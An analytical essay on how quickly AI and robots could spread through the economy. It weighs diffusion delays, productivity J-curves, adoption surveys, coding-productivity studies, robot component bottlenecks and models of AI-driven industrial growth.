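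Some of the original evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Hospitals that tried a newer tool, made by the company Epic to detect sepsis, found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made the tool look accurate on past records, but was little help to a doctor who had not yet noticed the infection.

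The sepsis tool did not work, so it is weak evidence that organisations are slow to adopt AI. A hospital that refused to buy it made the right decision, and a better model would have removed the reason to refuse. The example fits Dwarkesh Patel's suspicion that "diffusion" can be an excuse for technology that is not good enough.

Legal work is a better example, since some of its obstacles would remain even if AI made no mistakes. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, start with the laws that stop people without a licence from giving legal advice. More than 70 per cent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York lets defendants respond by ticking boxes on a form, but some boxes use terms few non-lawyers know. When the charity Upsolve trained volunteers to explain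 the form, it had to ask a court for protection from the licensing laws. It won at first, then lost the protection on appeal. A company that offers an AI tool for the same purpose cannot be sure the tool is legal.

The second obstacle is that lawyers work against each other. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a legal document, and each side in a lawsuit responds by filing twice as many. Both clients pay as much as before, and neither gains an advantage. Something similar may have happened when companies began to store documents electronically. Documents became easier to search, but there were far more of them to request. The 200 largest American companies spent an average of $66 million each on their bigger lawsuits in 2000 and $115 million in 2008, though we don't know how much of the increase was due to electronic documents. Finally, judges still have to read what the lawyers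 file.

Licensing laws delay the adoption of AI, but an arms race between lawyers only reduces its economic effect. Every law firm could adopt AI this year and clients would still pay the same. A small economic effect is therefore not proof that a technology is spreading slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on Paul David's history of factory electrification. The comparison only partly fits AI, because an accountancy firm can start using AI without scrapping a working plant or building a new one. AI should therefore spread through offices faster than unit drive spread through factories, unless managers find it as hard to replace old procedures as factory owners found it to replace old buildings.

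### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a company takes staff time that could have gone into serving customers. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how this distorts productivity statistics. Statisticians count a new factory or data centre as output, but they mostly do not count a better procedure or a retrained team, even though these are also investments that pay off later.

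Suppose a company has 100 staff and sells £10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to redesign the company's work around AI. In the third year they return to their normal jobs, and everyone produces 20 per cent more than before.

| Year | Sales | Value of the redesign work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
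| 0 | £10m | – | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 | £9m | £1m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 | £9m | £1m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| 3 | £12m | – | £120,000 | £120,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by a third between years 2 and 3, although the actual increase is a fifth. Some of that actual increase is a return on the £2 million the company invested in the redesign, so statisticians who overlook the investment will attribute too much of the increase to general technical progress. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

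Michael Spence's version of the J-curve for AI includes spending on physical infrastructure. But the dip that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe comes from work that statisticians miss. Data centres do not cause that dip because they count as output straight away, even though they may take years to pay off.

After adjusting for unrecorded investment related to research, software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was about 16 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The estimate is uncertain because they had to infer the unrecorded investment from companies' stock market values.

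The theory does not predict how long the dip in productivity lasts. The dip lasts two years in the example above, but it could last twenty. The theory is also hard to test early on, because productivity would be just as disappointing if companies were wasting their time on a useless technology. We can tell the two cases apart only if productivity later rises.

Brynjolfsson thinks the rise has begun. Exponential View (2026) reports that in early 2026 he put American productivity growth at about 2.7 per cent a year and thought the economy was moving from an "investment valley" to a "harvest phase". Later figures for the year do not support this. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown by 2.1 per cent from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Growth should have been rising if companies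 were starting to benefit from their reorganisation.

Organisations can benefit from some uses of AI without changing first. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb from technologies like the dynamo. Light bulbs made people more productive as they spread, but the growth stopped once everyone had them. The dynamo led to further inventions and new ways of organising work, so its effects on growth lasted longer. An employee who asks a chatbot to improve a letter is using AI like a light bulb and benefits immediately. An insurance company that lets AI agents settle claims has to change its jobs, checks and contracts, and may wait years for a larger benefit.

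### Do individuals have to wait for their institutions?

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong users, because individuals can start using AI before their organisations adopt it. Before a hospital can use a sepsis tool, its managers have to approve the purchase, pay the supplier, connect the tool to the hospital's records and train the doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion can type the treatment plan into ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year.

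Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys presumably asked different doctors different questions. A doctor who has tried ChatGPT once may count as a user in one survey and not in the other. Neither survey's figure measures how often the doctors used AI or whether their patients benefited.

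The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users, not the average ones, determine the speed of adoption. This depends on whether bold users can take business from cautious ones. If 1 per cent of a country's workers are at firms that use AI to triple their output per worker, and nothing changes elsewhere, total output rises by only 2 per cent. If those firms expand until they employ half of the workers, total output doubles. An online retailer might expand quickly, but a hospital would need more buildings, licences and nurses.

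The future that the AI Futures Project describes depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces using AI, and most other firms hardly matter to it. AI companies are lightly regulated and know the technology better than anyone, so they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. AI could therefore speed up AI research within a few years even if it took decades to change hospitals and law firms. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting AI to help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to simplify regulations. Nobody has yet seen this happen on a large scale.

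The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to safety, which forced developers to put more cars on the road only gradually and so limited how much data they could collect. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more examples than a person does, and suggests that future systems may need fewer.

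AI that learns faster would shorten the development of a self-driving car, but the company would still have to show that the car was safe. Teenagers can drive after a short test, partly because one bad driver can do only limited damage. A software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, so regulators have reason to ask for evidence from millions of miles of driving. Better AI could shorten this testing only if regulators accepted other evidence, such as simulations.

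### Would more general AI need less reorganisation?

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as in the past century for ten years or more. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 per cent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

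Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required many expensive changes elsewhere at the same time. For example, a factory might need new suppliers, a new layout and differently trained workers before it could benefit from a faster machine. An AI system that could do everything a worker can could take over many tasks at once without much change to the rest of the process.

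Clancy described a model in which inventors have to complete a large number of tasks to make progress and cannot skip any. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, but the inventors they replace don't move to the other half, progress is no faster, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. If the inventors do move, twice as many people work on each remaining task and progress doubles. In general, if machines do a share a of the tasks, progress can speed up by a factor of

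1 / (1 − a).

This is 2 when machines do half of the tasks, 4 when they do three quarters and 20 when they do 95 per cent. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the same calculation for production. He says that if people still have to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before producers needed more workers.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to move people to new work. An accountant who loses their job needs time to become a heat pump installer, and someone has to decide which tasks to give to machines. Even very general AI would still require some of these organisational changes. The gain also depends on the speed of automation. Clancy showed that if machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year, and inventing becomes 1 per cent harder each year, growth stays at the rate of the past century.

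Clancy expected automation to remain gradual because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow and new medicines have to go through trials. Some jobs leave no written record that AI could learn from. Builders need planning permission, and many professions require a licence. People may also prefer a human teacher or judge. He did not think any one of these obstacles could prevent explosive growth, but he expected them to add up.

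If a company's plan to use AI faces 20 possible obstacles, and each has a 5 per cent chance of delaying it, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so nearly two thirds of such plans would be late. This rough calculation assumes that the obstacles are unrelated. If one change, such as a new law on liability, could remove several of them, delays would be less common.

Besiroglu replied that the obstacles would attract investment, because removing them would become very profitable. He said engineers could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one after another, and simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy thought much of this was speculative. He also argued that if some industries escaped the bottlenecks, their products would become so cheap that they would make up only a small part of the economy. By the end, Besiroglu considered anything between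 25 and 75 per cent a reasonable estimate.

Binder goes further than Besiroglu. He expects AI workers, particularly in software, to spread through the economy like newly arrived skilled labourers rather than like cars or trains. When a company hires an engineer, it explains the job and corrects the engineer's mistakes, but it does not need new roads or a new building. If AI can learn a job in the same way, the company needs little reorganisation at first. Binder accepts that diffusion could still take a few years, but considers this delay minor compared with the uncertainty over whether AI with such abilities will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

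Skilled labourers can also take years to find suitable work. Between 1990 and 1994, immigrants from the former Soviet Union increased Israel's population by 12 per cent, according to Friedberg's *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (2001). Many were engineers, doctors or scientists. Eckstein and Weiss (2004), in *On the Wage Growth of Immigrants*, found that these immigrants earned nothing extra on arrival for the skills they had brought. The wages of the most skilled then grew by about 8 per cent a year for ten years.

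Unlike the immigrants, AI workers would not have to learn Hebrew, and a company could copy one that had learned a job. But some of the immigrants needed local licences, and all needed employers to trust their qualifications. AI workers would face similar requirements. Binder's comparison therefore makes a delay of years more plausible than one of decades, if AI can learn a job as a person does. Companies cannot hire AI as an ordinary employee while they have to check most of its work.

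### How much do people and companies use AI?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes from this and other evidence that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the first two months show only how many people were curious, and that growth slowed sharply afterwards. The slowdown did not last, and by October 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

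The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is more convincing when it argues that how much people use a technology matters more than how many people use it. According to a survey it cites, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent of adults, but they were expensive, and buyers may have used them for more hours.

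More recent figures show use growing quickly from this low level. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that American workers used generative AI for 4.1 per cent of their working hours in November 2024 and 5.7 per cent in August 2025. At that rate the share would double about every 19 months and reach 23 per cent in late 2028. Growth may slow before then, as it does on any S-curve, or speed up as AI agents take on longer tasks. The early figures fit both a transition of several years and a much longer one.

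Surveys of companies give very different results depending on the questions used. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80 per cent of firms said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the past three years. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that only about 10 per cent of American firms used AI in late summer 2025. That survey includes many very small firms, and at the time it covered only AI used to produce goods or services.

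Another survey, of 750 corporate executives, found larger benefits. Best Practice AI (2026) reports that more than half of the firms had invested in AI and that productivity had risen, most of all in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains executives perceived were larger than the measured gains. The gap could be a J-curve, with benefits that have not yet appeared in the accounts, or the executives could be too optimistic.

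In Comin and Mestieri's terms, AI has a very short adoption lag but a low intensity of use. Most of the firms in these surveys could buy access to AI whenever they wanted, so a lack of infrastructure does not explain why their executives used it for less than two hours a week. We cannot tell from these surveys whether the firms were slow to reorganise or whether AI was not yet good enough for most of their work.

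Sometimes the obstacle to adoption is the product, rather than the organisation or the model, and a company can remove it very quickly. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users slower "thinking" models that gave better answers to difficult questions, but nearly a year later fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on a given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to thinking automatically, and use of these models rose steeply without users having to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a sign that AI companies have to work on products as well as models.

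### What happened when programmers used AI?

Software is a useful test because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, they record almost everything they do, and they can start using a new tool without a new building or licence. If organisational change delays the use of AI even in software, it will probably cause a longer delay in most other work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were apparently no worse than earlier ones.

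This is evidence against a delay of decades, because the firm doubled the measured output of its programmers without waiting for a new generation of managers. If other firms could do the same, they are delayed mainly because they have not decided to try. However, developers who have to meet a target can split one large change into two small ones, and a change may not be useful even if nobody reverses it. Colleagues also have twice as many changes to check, so the delay may move from writing code to reviewing it, as the study's title suggests.

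In another study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

We can explain the gap between coding and releases without assuming that anyone was slow to adopt AI. Suppose that writing code is 36 per cent of the work needed to release a program, and that the rest consists of deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the time per release falls to

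0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so developers can make about 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. But if AI also halved the time needed for everything else, they would more than double.

This result suggests that the delay occurs in the steps between writing code and releasing it. More computing capacity would not shorten those steps unless companies also used AI for them. Hiring more programmers would not shorten them much either, so even if AI could join a company as a skilled worker does, the company would have to reorganise its work. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or experiments never meant for release, and if so, the gap overstates the delay.

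The downloads suggest a limit outside the companies that write software. People have only so much time to try new programs, and many of the extra releases may not have interested them much. A software company could reorganise perfectly and still not find more users. But download counts leave out programs that people write for themselves or their employers. If AI lets a shop owner make a stock-keeping program in an afternoon, the shop may benefit the same day, even if nobody else downloads the program.

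## How long would it take to build robots and automated factories?

A shop owner can run a new AI program on a computer the shop already has, but a robot that stacks shelves has to be built in a factory. Its motors, gears and batteries come from other factories, and all these factories need metal and electricity. Little of the necessary capacity exists today, so the view that building infrastructure causes a long delay is stronger for robots than for AI software.

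### Robot production in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

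Humanoid output is growing fastest, but it started from almost nothing. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The figure for quadrupeds is a better guide, since companies already use them for inspection and security. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so their large total does not mean factories are ready to make robot workers.

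The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that sit between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, enough of each type for 500,000 humanoids. This limit assumes that humanoids get every reducer, although other machines also use them. Torque sensors and some types of screw would run short at 1 million to 3 million humanoids a year, while cameras and batteries are plentiful.

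In 2025, manufacturers made only about a thirtieth as many humanoids as the supply of reducers allowed, so reducers were not a bottleneck. Even free reducers would hardly have increased the use of humanoids, because the robots could do so little. Reducers would become a bottleneck only after AI had made humanoids useful enough for buyers to want millions of them.

Manufacturers could then expand the supply. Reducers have to be accurate to micrometres, but unlike computer chips they can be made outside a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could quadruple by 2030 under current plans and grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. But more dexterous robots would need more reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

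### If demand surged at the end of 2027

Suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid output to have reached about 200,000 a year by then and to be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold each year. If the surge raised this multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, as in the comparable wartime cases, output would grow 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold each year and reach roughly 10 million to 30 million a year after three years.

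Their estimates based on factories and parts are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. The table gives annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type | Achievable | Plausible | Near the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

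Humanoid production can reach the lowest range without growing any faster than it does now. If output kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 16-fold in three years, to 3.2 million a year. Reaching 10 million in the same time would take between five and six doublings, or one about every six months, roughly as fast as American tank production grew in the Second World War. If output barely grew in 2028, it would have to double about every four months afterwards, faster than in any of the wartime cases. Ten million a year by the end of 2030 is therefore possible but should not be the central forecast.

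Factory space would be a smaller problem than this growth rate suggests. The American company Agility has a humanoid factory of 70,000 square feet and aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60 per cent of that, so

6,000 robots / 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year.

At this density, making 10 million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet, or 10 square kilometres, of factory space. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, a similar density, so the estimate is reasonable for a mature factory. But Agility's factory currently makes at most 500 robots a year, and making 10 million a year at its current density would need more than twelve times as much space.

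Denain and Rivière estimate that these factories would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. Agility plans to employ 500 in its factory. At the same number of workers per square foot, these factories would employ nearly 800,000. Large factories should need fewer workers per square foot, but the gap is wide enough to make Denain and Rivière's estimate doubtful. Even 800,000 workers could be hired, since most of the jobs need little training.

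### How fast could machines build more machines?

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which would matter once many robots were working. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and factories otherwise kept using 2017 methods.

Binder uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. For example, they list the electricity, ore and machining that aluminium smelters buy. The latest detailed tables describe about 400 industries in 2017. Other official tables show what buildings and equipment each industry uses and how quickly they wear out. Binder adds the cost of the robots and computing that would replace each industry's workers. He then assumes that people consume nothing and finds the mix of industries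 that can reproduce itself fastest.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel:

- Making £100 of machines a year takes £50 of steel and £75 of installed machines.
- Making £100 of steel a year takes £100 of installed machines.
- A tenth of all installed machines wear out each year.

To make £100 of machines a year, the economy needs £75 of machines in its machine factories and £50 of machines in the steelworks that supply the £50 of steel, for a total of £125. Each year, £12.50 of the new machines replace worn-out ones and £87.50 add to the stock. The stock grows by 87.5/125, or 70 per cent a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in about a year.

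With 400 industries, Binder writes the same balance as

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. In the example, this mix is two parts machines to one part steel.

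The table below shows Binder's main results in years per doubling. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it. The last column assumes that factories run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with pauses for maintenance.

| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
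| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter use, and buildings take 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly than one that could manufacture workers would, because it consumes about four fifths of its output and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. By Binder's estimate, a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in about six weeks. His tables show the economy's doubling time rising from about 11 months to 18 if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, although he wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

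### The first doubling is slower

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the economy in the example has the same £125 of machines, but £100 of them are in steelworks and only £25 in machine factories. It can then make only £33 of machines a year. After replacing £12.50 of worn-out machines, it grows by 17 per cent a year instead of 70. Growth speeds up as new machines go to the machine factories, but this takes time.

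The United States has many shops, offices and houses but few machine factories. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output and would be 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's economy to that one without letting anybody's consumption fall. In the model, machinery and metal production can double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital.

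If factories run day and night and there are no construction delays, the output of utilities doubles in 2.4 years. If new capital takes half a year to enter use and the economy invests half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because most are still in use or, like houses, would be of little help in a factory.

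The first doubling, in 4.3 years, means growing by about 17 per cent a year, not far above the 14 per cent a year by which China's electricity output grew between 2004 and 2007. The next doubling would require about 35 per cent a year, which is far outside past experience. The later years of the forecast therefore depend much more on robots doing something unprecedented than the first few years do.

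Even so, the model may be too optimistic about the early stages. It groups the economy into 71 industries, so it doesn't capture shortages of particular parts, such as reducers or large transformers. It also assumes that a planner starts investing in the right industries immediately, whereas real companies would first have to be convinced that the robots worked and that demand would last. Binder acknowledges that investors might take time to respond and that early construction might be slower than he assumes. He adds that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by the time such AI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

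### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a path with three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, for example by watching a worker through a phone and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs.

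This estimate is probably too high. Better instructions do not give a steelworks more ore or a larger furnace. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* also points out that metal and chemical plants mostly run day and night already. Binder finds much less to gain from better management. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average one from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

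In the second stage, robots replace the workers, so factories can make more robots without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time from American manufacturing. Manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as those are worth. Running factories day and night under better management could shorten this to a year or less.

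The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year earns back its price in five months. But the $100,000 price assumes that the maker can use existing factories. Once companies have to build new ones quickly, the doubling time rises to one or two years, although cheap AI engineers might reduce it to about one year.

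The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes that it is likely to be "a few years". The longer figure is more believable for the first robots, because the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Binder's method is more reliable than either calculation because it includes the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

In the third stage, very small machines would build almost anything and double in number in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this doubling time on how quickly animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double in days, but they can't build industrial plants such as steelworks, and no one has made a machine that works this way. The third stage therefore has little bearing on how long the first robots would take to spread.

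### How much depends on the assumptions?

*The Industrial Explosion* assumes that robot owners reinvest everything, as Davidson acknowledged in a reply on the essay. If they reinvested only 20 per cent, as the economy does today, doubling would take five times as long. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He argues that competition would keep investment high, because a country that consumed more would soon fall behind. This is plausible for rival armed forces, but a company will not keep building machines unless it expects somebody to buy what they make.

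Binder's calculation assumes AI can already do all the work, and gives no date for when that will be true. It needs this assumption only for mining, energy, construction and manufacturing. An economy could double its output of steel and machines every year while people still worked as doctors and babysitters. Moving people to the few tasks machines cannot do, as Binder suggested in his earlier reply, would also help for the first few doublings. But Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is right that Binder's work shows such growth is possible and gives very little indication of how likely it is. Clancy argued in the debate with Besiroglu that earlier transformative technologies did not produce explosive growth. Binder would reply that none of them could replace workers in general.

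**Production methods.** Assuming the production methods of 2017 probably underestimates how fast the economy could grow. Robots don't need offices, and an owner who expects the economy to double in a year has little reason to buy a machine that lasts thirty years. If labour were cheap, companies might also return to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain than the original result, partly because its figures for how much more cheaply companies could build each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude, not from measurements.

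**Construction delays.** Delays matter more as growth gets faster. In Binder's simplest model,

g = a × e^(−gL),

where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the wait before new capital starts work. If a is 0.8 a year, the economy doubles in 10 months with no delay, 14 months with a half-year delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. Suppose better methods then double a to 1.6. Without a delay, the doubling time halves to 5 months, but with a two-year delay it only falls from 22 months to 15.

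Long delays slow overall growth less when they occur in a small industry. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that companies typically spend more than a decade exploring for minerals and assessing a site, then over four years planning and building the mine. Davidson replied that even if a mine takes three years to build, the number of robots could double every year, with each three-year round of construction producing eight times as many mines as the last.

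Binder's figures support this reply when growth is steady. If the economy doubles every year, a three-year wait has the same effect as making a mine eight times as expensive. Even a tenfold increase in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower his growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. But somebody has to start building eight times as many mines three years before the metal is needed, and nobody will have done so when demand first surges.

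In the third part of the series, Binder counts the three months it takes to make a large transformer but not the years that buyers wait for one. This is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its transformer production, because the long wait exists only while there are too few factories. But anyone building the first robot factories would still face that wait.

**Permits and local consent.** Binder accepts that regulation would slow construction, and the four-to-eight-month estimate assumes that builders spend no time on permits. Forethought's summary of an interview with him says output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His calculations partly support this. The economy would still double in about a year and a half if buildings took two extra years to enter use and equipment took three extra months.

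Refusing permission for a factory prevents it from being built, rather than only delaying it. Binder argues that if one American state kept robots out, builders would move to another, and that if the whole United States did so, China would gain a much larger industrial base. This is a good argument about factories, but it applies less well to mines, which have to be where the ore is, and to power lines, which have to cross the land between the power plant and its users. The votes against data centres in November 2026, three months after Binder made the argument, also suggest that many places could refuse at once.

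Governments that can overrule local objections may therefore build faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have this structural advantage. The contrast between high-speed rail in China and California suggests they might, though much of China's advantage came from planning and standard designs rather than overriding opponents.

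### Lead times first, doubling times later

People who expect robots to spread slowly may be thinking of either a long lead time or a long doubling time. The table shows how robot output would grow under three combinations of the two, starting from 1 in the year demand surges. For simplicity, output stays at 1 until the first new capacity opens.

| Wait for first new capacity | Doubling time after that | Output in year 3 | Output in year 5 | Output in year 10 |
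|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 4 | 16 | 512 |
| 4 years | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 1.6 | 2.5 | 8 |

In year 5, an economy with a long lead time looks much like one with a slow doubling time, but by year 10 the economy with the long lead time produces eight times as much as the other. Neither five years of disappointing robot sales nor a quick start would therefore show whether Binder's growth rates were right.

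Ordering reducers and transformers before demand surges, or approving sites in advance, could shorten the initial delay by several years but would not change how quickly output doubled afterwards. The doubling time would depend on how much of their output owners reinvested, how much capital each new factory needed and how much of the work still required people. Denain and Rivière's estimates of parts and factories are more useful than Binder's growth rates for forecasting robot numbers three years after a surge in demand. In a forecast for fifteen years after the surge, whether output doubles every year or every three years matters more than an error of a few years in the lead time.
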